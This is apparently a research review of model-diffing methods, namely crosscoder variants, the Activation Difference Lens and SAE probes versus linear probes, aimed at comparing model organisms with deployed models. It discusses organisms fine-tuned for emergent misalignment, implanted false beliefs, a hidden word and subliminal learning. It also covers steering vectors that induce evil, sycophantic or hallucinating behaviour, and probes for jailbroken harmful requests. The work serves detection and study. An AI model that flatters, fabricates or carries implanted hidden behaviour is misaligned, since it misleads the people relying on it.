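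The most serious limit for comparing mechanisms is that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept that chat training created from an existing one that chat training applied to different texts. In the 100-token example, the ideal solution has a shared refusal latent for 60 tokens and a chat-only refusal latent for 30. Refusal is not active in the base model on those 30 tokens, so both of the chat-only latent's ratios are zero and it passes every test for being chat-specific, even though the base model already has the same refusal direction. "Chat-specific" may therefore mean only that the base model does not use the concept on those tokens.

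Comparing decoder vectors within the dictionary could catch the simplest false chat-only latents, which would point in the same direction as a shared latent. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found no chat-only latent whose direction closely matched that of a shared or base-only latent. This makes such duplicates less likely in that crosscoder, but the search would have missed a concept that kept its meaning while its direction shifted by 30 degrees.

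The difficulty arises because a latent's single strength does not show which model caused it to fire. Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) found a partial way around this in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*. They studied a training method in which a small student model writes answers and learns from a teacher model's judgement of each token. They trained each BatchTopK crosscoder on three models together: the student before training, the student after training, and the teacher.

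Yu and colleagues measure how a student's use of each latent changes during training with a method they call the swap readout. They put the same student's activation in both student inputs of the encoder and keep the teacher's input unchanged. They do this once with the student from before training and once with the student from after training. Feeding in the trained student's activation alone, with the earlier student's input left empty, does not work. The encoder adds up weighted inputs from the two students, and their activations differ by only 7–12% of their norm, so training determines only the sum of the weights. Weights of 1 and 1 give almost the same result as weights of 5 and −3 when both inputs are present, but a very different result with only the first. With the swap readout, the total weight is 2 in both cases.

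The decoder vectors suggested that almost nothing had changed, and the readout also indicated that the student neither gained nor lost concepts. On 3 million held-out tokens, every latent that fired at least ten times in one version of the student also fired in the other. More than 98% of the frequently used latents changed their firing rate by less than 20%. But about one in ten of the latents active on a given token did change. After training with one of the teachers, a latent for the word "Wait", which reasoning models often use when they go back over a step, fired 35% less often. It fired 34% less often in that teacher than in the original student.

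Yu and colleagues also showed that such changes in use can affect accuracy. Students that first practised on the teacher's own answers did better after the main training. When the researchers imposed the resulting change in latent activity on a student that had skipped the practice, without altering its weights, its accuracy came close to that of the students that had practised. Applying the same change to shuffled latents did not have this effect. So two models can have the same concepts, with decoder vectors of the same length and direction, and still behave differently because they use those concepts at different moments. In this way too, a model organism and a deployed model can share a latent without sharing a mechanism.

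The readout needs two inputs from nearly identical models and a third input whose activation stays fixed. A separately trained model organism and deployed model would not meet this condition, and there would be no equivalent sum of weights to use.

Other researchers have since adopted BatchTopK. Yu and colleagues chose it because of the artifacts that Minder and colleagues had described, and *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which looks for the effects of narrow fine-tuning, uses it for the same reason. Switching to BatchTopK removes most of the false chat-only latents, but researchers still sort the latents by decoder norm after training. Jiralerspong and Bricken point out that latents exclusive to one model are identified only at that stage in a standard crosscoder, and they instead reserve latents for each model in advance.

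## Crosscoders rebuilt to find differences between models

A BatchTopK crosscoder avoids most false chat-only latents, but its bias towards shared latents can make it miss real differences. The bias also affects which concepts get a latent. If a crosscoder has room for one more latent, using it for a concept that both models use on 1% of tokens, with strength 1, would lower each model's average squared error by 0.01, or 0.02 in total. A concept that only one model uses would have to appear on 2% of tokens to give the same total reduction. If there are more concepts than latents, training fills the dictionary with shared concepts and leaves out equally common ones that only one model uses.

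Jiralerspong and Bricken saw this preference on synthetic data, where they knew every concept in advance. Every crosscoder design they tried learned concepts exclusive to one model later in training than shared concepts. *Delta-Crosscoder* argues that the narrow fine-tuning behind many model organisms makes the problem worse, because the changes it causes are small and rare and barely affect the reconstruction error.

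### Latents that both models must share

In February 2025, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues proposed a design called designated shared features, which reserves part of the dictionary for what the two models have in common. As Jiralerspong and Bricken describe it, about a tenth of the latents have the same decoder vector for both models, and a weaker sparsity penalty lets them fire more often. These latents should absorb the common content and leave the others free to specialise. Researchers then use relative decoder norm, as before, to look for model-specific latents in the remaining 90%.

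A shared decoder vector makes sense only if a concept has the same direction in both models, so it suits a base model and its fine-tuned version better than two models trained independently. Models can't share a decoder vector if their activations have different numbers of dimensions.

Forcing both models to share a vector can also hide a difference between them. Suppose deception has strength 4 in a model organism and strength 1 in a deployed model. The best common vector has length 2.5, which makes the concept look equally strong in both. If the deployed model lacks the concept, a common vector of length 2 still cuts the total squared error from 16 to 8, so training may keep it. A latent designated as shared is therefore not evidence that both models have the concept.

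Counting shared latents can mislead for a similar reason. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) forced 6% of a crosscoder's latents to be shared. They compared three small open models with versions trained by six methods that push a model towards answers people prefer. KTO and ORPO left the most latents shared. After KTO, a linear probe separated preferred from rejected answers better than before. After ORPO, the probe did worse in two of the three models, and Llama 3.2 3B's score on MT-Bench, a general test of chat ability, fell from 6.33 to 2.12. Many of the latents still shared after ORPO had weakened, but Sinha and colleagues ran no interventions to check whether this caused the declines.

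### Latents reserved for one model

The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, which Jiralerspong and Bricken published in February 2026, divides the dictionary into three sets before training: $I_A$ for model A, $I_B$ for model B, and $I_S$ for both. Each model's activations pass only through its own set and the shared one, so the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \Big\|\mathbf{h}^A-\sum_{j\in I_A\cup I_S} f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j^A\Big\|^2+\Big\|\mathbf{h}^B-\sum_{j\in I_B\cup I_S} f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j^B\Big\|^2+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

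The last term, with $\alpha = 0.03$, revives latents that have stopped firing. A latent in $I_A$ has no decoder vector for model B, so model B's error cannot pull it towards a shared concept. It also reads only model A, which removes the ambiguity in ordinary crosscoders about which model caused a latent to fire.

To test the design, Jiralerspong and Bricken built synthetic activations from 2,048 concepts, each a random direction in 256 dimensions. Each model had 51 exclusive concepts. To imitate two architectures, they passed model B's concepts through a random linear map with a small shift. They trained each kind of crosscoder on 800 million pairs of activations and repeated the test with five seeds. They counted a concept as found if some decoder vector had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

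The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder found more of the concepts exclusive to one model than either a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared features. Its lead was largest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, which is probably normal for real models. It also usually mislabelled more latents as exclusive. Some of these represented shared concepts, and others matched no concept.

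In the synthetic data, a concept is either absent from a model or present at the same strength and on the same tokens as in the other model. The data therefore leave out the cases that caused the L1 crosscoder's errors on Gemma, which were weaker copies of a concept and concepts that the two models use on different texts. The comparison is also unfair to designated shared features, because the random map gives every shared concept a different direction in each model, and one common decoder vector cannot fit both. The test therefore provides little evidence about how that design performs on a base model and its fine-tuned version.

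### Llama compared with Qwen

Jiralerspong and Bricken then compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from Meta, with Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Their crosscoder had 131,072 latents, with 5% reserved for each model, and was trained on 100 million pairs of activations from the models' middle layers. The models split text differently, so one may have a single token for "1989" where the other has "198" and "9". In such cases, the researchers paired the activation for the whole word with the activation for its last piece. This alignment worked on 992 of 1,000 test texts.

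One of the latents reserved for Qwen fires on Chinese human rights issues and political dissent. Qwen normally refuses to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Adding the latent's decoder vector made it write something close to propaganda, while subtracting the vector made its answer more truthful. Other Qwen latents concern Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese loans to developing countries. A latent reserved for Llama made that model insist on American superiority.

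A standard crosscoder on the same pair found one broad version of the Chinese politics latent, but ranked it only 1,898th by relative decoder norm. A researcher who read just the top thousand latents would have missed it. Both designs explained 81.7% of the variance, so reserving latents did not reduce reconstruction quality.

The same method, used to compare OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B, found a latent in GPT-OSS that controls refusals on copyright grounds. Jiralerspong and Bricken hadn't known about this difference between the models. When they amplified the latent, GPT-OSS cited copyright concerns and declined to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

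### When the design sets the norm to zero

In a standard crosscoder, a short decoder vector for Qwen is some evidence that Qwen lacks the concept, because training could have made the vector long. Even among the 500 latents that leaned most towards Llama, the Qwen vector was typically still about an eighth as long as the Llama one. In a Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, a latent reserved for Llama has its Qwen vector set to zero before training starts, so the zero is not evidence that Qwen lacks the concept. The latent is trained to lower Llama's error, and it can do that by representing any concept the shared latents leave out, whether or not Qwen has it too.

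If this crosscoder were trained on two identical copies of Llama, its roughly 13,000 reserved latents would probably still fill up with ordinary concepts, because the roughly 118,000 shared latents can't represent everything in the model. Each of those concepts would look completely exclusive to one copy, even though both copies have it. Jiralerspong and Bricken report no control of this kind.

Their comparison of Llama and Qwen shows signs of the same thing. Of the 6,553 latents reserved for each model, 5,929 stayed in use for Qwen and 5,178 for Llama. Most of these had a clear description, which was far too many to check by hand, so Claude 4.1 Opus, a model from Anthropic, picked out 251 Qwen latents and 351 Llama latents for a closer look. Most of them concerned general safety topics, and the same topics appeared for both models. For example, Llama has a reserved latent for instructions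 on exploiting software, and Qwen has one for hacking techniques.

Both models refuse such requests in much the same way. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that some of these latents are false positives, or that the two models produce the same refusals through different internal computations. The first explanation would mean that the crosscoder split a shared feature in two, which is compatible with a shared mechanism, while the second would count against one. The partition would look the same in either case, so it can't distinguish the two explanations.

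The political latents are more convincing, since Llama's reserved set had no counterpart to the Chinese government latents and Qwen's had none to American exceptionalism. But they are a small minority. Even if Qwen had 100 real peculiarities and its reserved set caught them all, they would make up less than 2% of the latents in use in that set. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most exclusive latents don't reflect meaningful differences in behaviour. They recommend the method for listing candidates, which researchers should then test by steering.

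### The exclusivity score

Because the decoder norms could not show whether a reserved latent was exclusive, Jiralerspong and Bricken devised a test that does not rely on the crosscoder. They fit a linear map with a constant offset that predicts one model's activations from the other's, a technique known as model stitching. To score a Llama latent, they pass its decoder vector through the map, then steer Llama with the original and Qwen with the translation. They steer at eleven strengths on open prompts such as "What's on your mind?" Claude 4.1 Opus rates how similar the effects are from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating, so an exclusivity score of 5 means the effect did not carry over.

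They sampled 500 latents of each type and kept only those that were active, interpretable and clearly affected the model's text. Most latents from the reserved sets scored near 5. The standard crosscoder's most lopsided latents split into two groups, with many scoring 1. Shared latents scored almost the same in both designs. This is moderate evidence that the reserved latents are harder to transfer than those a researcher would select by norm.

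A failed transfer can also mean that the map between the models is poor. In one published example with an exclusivity score of 5, a Llama latent made Llama talk about floating islands, while the translated vector made Qwen repeat that the user is the user. Qwen can probably represent a floating island. A random sample of latents with a score of 5 includes Llama latents for hiking trails and winter storms, and Qwen latents for leap-year calculations and a web programming framework. Since latents like these also score 5, the same score is weak evidence that the political latents are special.

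The map's constant offset may be part of the problem. A steering vector is a difference between activations, so the offset should cancel out. However, the formula as written in the paper adds the same offset to every translated vector. In three of the five published examples, the steered Qwen ends up repeating phrases about "the user". The shared offset could cause this repetition, but so could ordinary breakdown under strong steering.

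### Carrying a steering vector across

A different experiment is closer to what a researcher with a model organism needs, because it starts from a behaviour in one model and tries to reproduce it in another. Jiralerspong and Bricken used another group's method to obtain vectors that make Llama evil, sycophantic (given to flattery) or prone to hallucination (making things up). They then translated these vectors for Qwen using only the shared latents. For a Llama vector $\mathbf{v}^A$, they took the ten shared latents with the closest Llama decoder vectors and averaged the same latents' Qwen decoder vectors:

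$$\mathbf{v}^{B}=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\mathbf{d}_i^{B}}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\cos(\mathbf{d}_i^{A},\mathbf{v}^{A})$$

They rescaled the result to the length of the original. The closest decoder vectors in the dictionary had cosines of 0.35 with the evil vector, 0.38 with the sycophancy vector and 0.26 with the hallucination vector, so the three vectors were not simply copies of dictionary latents.

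The translated sycophancy vector made Qwen agree and flatter much as Llama had, and the translated hallucination vector made it invent Nobel Prize winners. The evidence is a few sample answers, with no rates measured over many prompts, but it is the best sign that shared latents correspond across two architectures.

The translated vectors don't show that the two models flatter or hallucinate by the same mechanism. Only a few of the ten latents behind the hallucination vector, such as the one for satirical news, have much to do with making things up. Others represent formal writing, corporate language and numbered lists. The translation transferred the effect without identifying what in Llama produces it. It also showed only that Qwen can be pushed into flattery, not that Qwen uses the same direction when it flatters on its own. A researcher could test that by subtracting the translated vector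 from a model that already flatters and checking whether the flattery stops.

### A loss on the difference itself

Jiralerspong and Bricken found in preliminary tests that their design can struggle when one model is a fine-tuned version of the other. *Delta-Crosscoder*, a March 2026 paper co-written by Jiralerspong, addresses that case with three changes to the crosscoder.

The first change splits the dictionary into 20% shared latents and 80% unshared latents. Each group has its own budget of active latents per token, with a larger one for the shared group, so the shared latents cannot displace the unshared ones.

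The second change is an extra term in the loss, with a weight of 0.005. It requires the non-shared latents to predict the difference between the fine-tuned model's activation and the base model's:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta=\Big\|\big(\mathbf{h}^{\text{ft}}-\mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}\big)-\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{non-shared}} f_j\,\big(\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{ft}}-\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\big)\Big\|^2$$

Suppose an activation has length 50 in the base model, and fine-tuning adds a vector of length 1 to it. That change is a tiny part of what the crosscoder has to reconstruct under the ordinary loss, but it is all that remains when the base model's activation is subtracted from the fine-tuned model's.

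The last change is to the training text. The base model and the fine-tuned model each answer 100,000 ordinary prompts, and both models then process all the answers. The fine-tuned model's answers are likely to contain traces of its new behaviour even when the prompts are unrelated to it.

The non-shared latents keep a decoder vector for each model, and training sets the length of both. A large difference between the two lengths is therefore learned, whereas the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder fixes it in advance.

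The paper tests the method on ten organisms with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Six show emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad advice makes a model misbehave in other areas too. Two were trained to believe a falsehood, one about baking cakes and the other about a Kansas vote on abortion. Another hides the word "gold" in a guessing game, and the last came to prefer cats after training on lists of numbers, an effect called subliminal learning. For each organism, the researchers took the three non-shared latents that leaned most towards the fine-tuned model, steered with them, and read the texts that activated them most.

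The paper counts an organism as recovered if at least one latent passes these checks. The table compares the method with designated shared features and with plain BatchTopK crosscoders that keep 200 or 400 latents active:

| Organisms | Delta-Crosscoder | Designated shared features | BatchTopK, 200 active | BatchTopK, 400 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment, Qwen 2.5 7B (3) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
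| Emergent misalignment, Llama 3.1 8B (3) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden word (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Subliminal learning (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| False belief, Kansas vote (1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| False belief, cakes (1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **10** | **6** | **5** | **4** |

Elsewhere, the paper gives four rather than five for the BatchTopK crosscoder with 200 active latents. The lead over designated shared features comes from four organisms, three of which are the same Llama model after the same kind of training. A single difficulty with that model could explain most of the lead. The paper also reports no repeats with other seeds, and the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder was not run on these organisms.

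Some of the ten successes were weak. Steering the subliminal learning organism on unrelated prompts had inconsistent effects, and the same latent made the base model talk about dogs and dolphins as well as cats. The clearest case is the cake organism. The base model had not been trained on the false documents, and without steering it correctly disagreed that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F. When the researchers added the cake organism's latent, it agreed. So a direction that stands out only after fine-tuning can still affect the base model's behavior.

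By default, the training text also included the organism's own fine-tuning data, which nobody would have for a model that went wrong on its own. Leaving it out made little difference in the two settings where the researchers tried it. They also tried a dictionary about six times larger, in which the one or two main latents for an organism split into about six narrower ones. They did not remove any of the three changes to see which one was responsible for the results.

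### What the 0% false-positive rate counts

*Delta-Crosscoder* reports false positive rates of 0% for its own method and 40% for designated shared features. The paper counts an organism as a false positive when a method finds no working latent for it, so these are miss rates. Its own method missed no organisms, and designated shared features missed four out of ten. A false positive would normally be a latent that the method wrongly attributes to fine-tuning, which these figures don't measure.

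The paper's other remarks allow a rough count of how many of the 30 candidate latents, three for each of ten organisms, had an effect. The paper says that in most settings only the top candidate did. If that were true of all ten organisms, 20 of the 30, or 67%, would have had no effect. Its descriptions of individual organisms mention two working latents for each emergent misalignment organism and for the hidden word, and one for each of the others, which makes about 17 and leaves 43% without an effect. Either way, a researcher should expect some of the top three to have no effect, though these latents may still reflect real changes from fine-tuning, because a latent can differ between two models and yet do nothing noticeable under steering.

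A more relevant test in the paper compares two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In this paper, the relative decoder norm is one decoder vector's length divided by the sum of both lengths, so 0.5 means the lengths are equal. Every non-shared latent had a value between 0.492 and 0.506, and none had a clear effect when used for steering. The method therefore doesn't find differences where none exist, which the design of the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder cannot guarantee.

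Comparing two identical models is an easy test, because their activations on the same text are identical and the difference the latents are trained to predict is zero everywhere. But a model organism and a deployed model will always differ in many ways unrelated to the misbehaviour. A harder control would fine-tune one copy on harmless text and check whether the top three latents seem just as meaningful.

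### Comparing two models without a dictionary

In many of these experiments, the goal is to find out what fine-tuning changed, which is also possible without a crosscoder. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, another 2025 paper with Minder as first author, introduces the Activation Difference Lens. This method takes the difference between the two models' activations and decodes it into words through the model itself. According to *Delta-Crosscoder*, a language model then questions the model organism and refines its guesses over several rounds.

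To compare the two methods, the researchers showed GPT-5.2 a few texts and steered answers from each Delta-Crosscoder latent and had it guess what the organism had been trained to do. Its guesses received scores from 1 to 5 for accuracy, with 2 for getting the general subject right. For the Activation Difference Lens, the researchers used the best score the earlier paper reports for each task. The two methods scored about the same on emergent misalignment and false beliefs, and both got full marks on the hidden word. The lens did better on subliminal learning, probably because its investigator could keep asking questions.

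The two sets of scores come from different procedures, so small gaps between them mean little. But the crosscoder shows no advantage in working out what a model organism was trained to do. Its other advantages are that it needs no investigator and outputs a latent that a researcher can steer with and examine further.

Comparing what the models write is even simpler. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same 1,000 user prompts and had a language model list the differences between each pair of answers. They grouped similar differences, summarised each group as a hypothesis such as "model A gives riskier advice", and tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. They compared this with a method that runs the answers through a separate model fitted with an SAE and looks for latents that fire more often on one model's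 answers. Both methods use only text, so the study doesn't test crosscoders or look inside the models being compared.

The two methods were about equally accurate. Both detected the harmful advice given by a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The harmful-advice hypothesis applied to only 17 of the new prompts (3.4%), but it identified the right model on all 17. Only the language-model method detected that the fine-tuned model's answers were shorter, averaging 68 tokens compared with 496 for the other model.

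Both methods failed on an organism trained to assume that its user is female. Kempf and colleagues later found that the organism had never stated this assumption in its answers to their prompts. They think that access to the model's internals might have revealed it. A crosscoder could be worth the effort in cases like this, although these are also the cases where its findings would be hardest to confirm from behaviour. Comparing outputs can't replace a crosscoder for studying shared mechanisms, because two models can write the same flattering answers for different reasons. The comparison is still a useful first check, since finding what is plain from the text doesn't require a crosscoder.

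### Three seeds on real models

Researchers have measured how often an SAE latent returns when the seed changes. These papers contain much less evidence of this kind for crosscoders on real models. *Delta-Crosscoder* reports no repeated runs. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained their Llama and Qwen crosscoder with three seeds and listed the politically interesting latents that appeared in the reserved sets each time.

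Ten topics appeared in at least one run. Only the broad Chinese politics latent appeared in all three. American exceptionalism, Hong Kong, Taiwan and Chinese lending each appeared in two. The other five, including Covid-19's origins and the South China Sea, each appeared in one. Nine of the ten topics appeared in the first run. Of those nine, two also appeared in the second run and four in the third.

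These numbers don't measure how likely a latent is to reappear in another run. Jiralerspong and Bricken looked at only a few latents out of thousands and matched them by the topic of their descriptions, which is a looser test than comparing decoder vectors. Even the one consistent latent's description changed somewhat, from Chinese human rights and dissent in the first run to authoritarian and communist governments in general in the second. Neither paper matches latents one by one across seeds, so it remains unclear what share of a crosscoder's latents would reappear on real models.

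A new seed could also change whether a concept counts as shared by both models or specific to one. American exceptionalism was missing from Llama's reserved latents in the second run. The crosscoder may have learned it as a shared latent, or it may not have learned it at all. Jiralerspong and Bricken list only the reserved latents, so their results don't show which.

A researcher who wants to claim that a model organism and a deployed model share a feature, or that they don't, should therefore train several crosscoders on the same pair and check whether the closest match to the latent in question is shared or reserved in each one. This takes modest compute for models of this size. Jiralerspong and Bricken needed about a day on three high-end GPUs to collect the activations, and about a day on one GPU to train each crosscoder.

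## Sparse autoencoders compared with simple probes

A researcher who wants to know whether two models flatter users for the same reason already knows which concept to look for. They could collect flattering and honest answers from each model and train a linear probe to tell them apart, without using a dictionary. Dictionary latents change with the random seed, the dictionary size and the training rule, so they need some advantage over probes to be worth using. One plausible advantage is that, if latents stand for real concepts, a classifier built from a few of them might ignore accidental patterns, such as answer length, that a probe on the raw activations could pick up. Researchers tested this in several ways in 2025, and simple probes mostly did better.

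### A test on 113 classification tasks

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, ranging from easy ones, such as whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room", to hard ones, such as whether a newspaper ran a headline on its front page. They ran each text through Google's Gemma 2 9B and recorded the layer 20 activation on the last token, because by then the model has read the whole text.

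For each SAE probe, the SAE converted activations into latent strengths, and a logistic regression was fitted to the $k$ latents whose average strength differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, with $k$ set to 16 or 128. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope and had about 16,000, 131,000 or 1 million latents. Five baseline methods used the raw activations instead: logistic regression, logistic regression on the main directions of variation, nearest neighbours, decision trees and small neural networks.

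Each probe's score is its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. A perfect probe scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

The main comparison, called the quiver of arrows, tests whether a researcher does better when SAE probes are among the available methods. For each task, the researcher picks the method with the best AUC on validation data, which is set aside for choosing between methods, and then reports that method's AUC on separate test data. Suppose the best baseline scores 0.90 on validation data and an SAE probe scores 0.91, so the researcher picks the SAE probe. If it then scores 0.87 on the test data and the baseline would have scored 0.89, adding SAE probes has lowered the test AUC by 0.02. Choosing by test score instead would let SAE probes win some tasks by luck.

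Under standard conditions, with up to 1,024 training examples per task, an SAE probe was the best choice on 14 of the 113 tasks. Adding SAE probes to the available methods slightly lowered the average test score. This small loss could come from having more methods to choose from, which makes it more likely that the chosen one did well on the validation data by chance. But SAE probes also did worse when Kantamneni and colleagues compared the best SAE probe directly with the best baseline.

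They had expected to lose this round, because an SAE discards part of each activation. They hoped SAE probes would do better where an ordinary probe is hard to train, and tested four such conditions:

| Condition | What the researchers varied | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Quiver with and without SAE probes | No meaningful gain at any size |
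| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% "yes" examples | Quiver with and without SAE probes | No meaningful gain at any ratio |
| Label noise | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression | No meaningful gain at any level |
| Shifted data | Eight tasks with altered test texts, 300 examples each | One SAE probe against logistic regression | SAE probes often worse |

The last two conditions needed a direct comparison because the validation data no longer resembled the test data, so it was a poor guide for choosing a method. With very few training examples, several methods often had perfect validation scores, and the researchers broke these ties in favour of the SAE probe, which gave it a slight advantage. The first three results also held on Llama 3.1 8B.

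Performance on shifted data matters most for comparing models, because a latent found in a model organism has to work on a different model and often on different text. One latent in the 131,000-latent SAE detected "living room" with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the test sentences into French. The latent fired on the English phrase and not at all on the French one. Its description, "mentions of living rooms or parlors in houses or apartments", did not indicate this difference.

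The researchers also tried removing latents that looked irrelevant. A language model ranked eight latents per task by how well their descriptions fitted the task, and the researchers dropped the low-ranked ones. This raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, but failed on a third. The gains were much smaller than the losses from the shift, so the main problem was probably that the latents were too narrow, not that they had picked up accidental patterns.

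### Gains that disappeared against better baselines

Several early results favoured SAEs until the researchers improved the baselines. Kantamneni and Engels say in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that this happened repeatedly throughout the project.

SAE probes beat baseline probes on 2.2% of the datasets when both read only the last token. Their win rate rose to 19.6% when they used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, while the baselines still read only the last token. It fell to 8.7% against a baseline that also read the whole text and learned which tokens to weight most heavily.

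Newer SAEs didn't clearly close the gap with simple probes. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight designs released between October 2023 and December 2024, including TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. Later designs did slightly better on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 113 tasks have since become a benchmark for SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) found it the most reliable of the benchmarks tested, though it was poor at distinguishing variants of the same design.

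### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a similar result on a task closer to AI safety. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in user requests, including those with jailbreaks, which are text added to trick a model into complying. A request counted as harmful even if the jailbreak worked and the model answered. Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both this study and the 113-task study, so the two results are not fully independent.

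The team trained probes on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B's chat version, with 4,046 examples. The harmful requests came from one public dataset and the harmless ones from another. The team disguised some of the harmful requests with four jailbreaks, and made some harmless requests look harmful, for example by asking the model only to count the words in a dangerous instruction. The shifted test set had 3,850 examples from other sources, with two jailbreaks and two ways of making harmless requests look harmful that were not in the training data.

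A linear probe on the raw activations had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and above 0.999 on the shifted set. Probes that used a single SAE latent could not fit the training data. Probes with five or more latents came close to the linear probe on familiar data but did distinctly worse on the shifted set. The team had predicted the opposite, that probes with few latents would do better on new jailbreaks.

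Gemma Scope's SAEs were not trained on the chat model's own replies, which might have put them at a disadvantage. The team therefore trained them further on chat data, but this closed only about half the gap.

In another experiment, they trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation to see how much the information lost in reconstruction mattered. On familiar data, the probe's AUC was only 0.0018 lower than with the original activations. On the shifted set, which had different jailbreaks, it was 0.048 lower, or 0.039 lower with the chat-trained SAE.

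However, SAEs contributed to the linear probe's near-perfect score. The team found a latent for question marks that separated the two classes very well, because the harmless dataset contained questions while the harmful one contained only instructions. They removed differences like this from the data before training any probe. Otherwise, the linear probe would presumably have learned them.

Smith and colleagues decided to give basic SAE research a lower priority and spend more time on other topics, including model diffing and model organisms of deception. The harmful-intent result alone would not have changed their minds, but other teams had found similar problems with using SAEs for probing, steering and removing knowledge from models. They also cited work by the safety organisation Apollo Research, in which linear probes detected deceptive behaviour better than SAE probes. They extended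 their doubts to crosscoders and other SAE-based methods, and speculated that the field had invested too heavily in them. They still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring unexplained behaviour, and kept using them for that.

### Why a probe can win

An SAE splits an activation into a bias, a sum of latents, and an error $\mathbf{e}$ that it fails to rebuild. The score of a linear probe with direction $\mathbf{w}$, leaving out the probe's own constant, can therefore be split the same way:

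$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{b} + \sum_j f_j(\mathbf{h})\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d}_j) + \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{e}$$

A probe on $k$ latents can use only $k$ terms of the sum, so it loses whatever the SAE left in the error term or spread over too many latents. It isn't simply a worse linear probe, though, because it has its own weights for those latents, and a latent's threshold can filter out weak signals.

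The SAE leaves out some features because it is trained to minimize overall reconstruction error. Suppose harmful intent adds a vector of length 3 to the activation on one token in a thousand. Ignoring it adds $9 \times 0.001 = 0.009$ to the average squared error. Ignoring a formatting feature of length 1 that appears on 5% of tokens adds 0.05. If the SAE has room for only one of them, it will learn the formatting feature. The linear probe trains on a dataset in which perhaps half the examples are harmful, so the concept is the main thing it has to learn.

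Splitting can also hurt an SAE probe. Suppose a dictionary has 40 narrow latents for weapons, fraud, poison and so on, each covering a different fortieth of the harmful requests. A probe with $k = 16$ detects 40% of them. The other 60% get the same score as harmless requests, so the AUC is $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.7$. A linear probe can use the sum of all 40 directions. Each direction then contributes only a weak signal, but that may be enough if harmless requests vary little along the sum.

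Smith and colleagues think their SAE probes probably failed for several reasons. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model. The SAE may have learned the right concepts badly, or missed some of them. It may also represent accidental patterns as clearly as the real signal, in which case choosing only a few latents doesn't stop a probe from relying on those patterns. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and they have different implications for matching two models. If the SAE learned a real concept badly, a better dictionary might make a match possible. If the model has no such concept, no dictionary will contain it, and the successful linear probe combines other things that happen to occur with harmful requests.

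Unlike dictionaries, simple probes are also stable across random seeds. Logistic regression with the usual penalty on squared weights has only one best solution, so two runs on the same data should both reach it. The probe's direction still depends on the training examples, so a different dataset could give a different direction.

### Detection and steering in AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether methods can detect a concept in text and also make a model express it. It used the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at two layers each, with 500 concepts per layer. A language model wrote the data, with 144 training examples per concept, half of which contained the concept. The test data also included difficult examples that used ambiguous words in another sense. For example, if the concept was a bank that lends money, the text might mention a river bank.

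The best detector was about as simple as a method can be. It subtracts the average activation over examples without the concept from the average over examples with it:

$$\mathbf{w} = \operatorname{mean}(\mathbf{h}\mid\text{concept present}) - \operatorname{mean}(\mathbf{h}\mid\text{concept absent})$$

The score for a token is the dot product of its activation with $\mathbf{w}$, and the score for a text is its highest token score. This difference in means needs no training, so it has no random seed.

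For steering, a language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that contains the concept but gets zero for fluency scores zero overall. Asking the model to include the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs did worse than difference in means on both detection and steering. Wu and colleagues' own method, which learns a single direction from labelled examples, was competitive on both.

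AxBench took its concepts from the published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so the SAE had a candidate latent for every concept. A missing latent can't explain the SAE's losses, but a wrong description could. Kantamneni and colleagues found such errors, including a latent that picked out places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989 but was described as "names of researchers and scientific authors". An SAE that loses on AxBench may therefore have a good latent for the concept with a different description.

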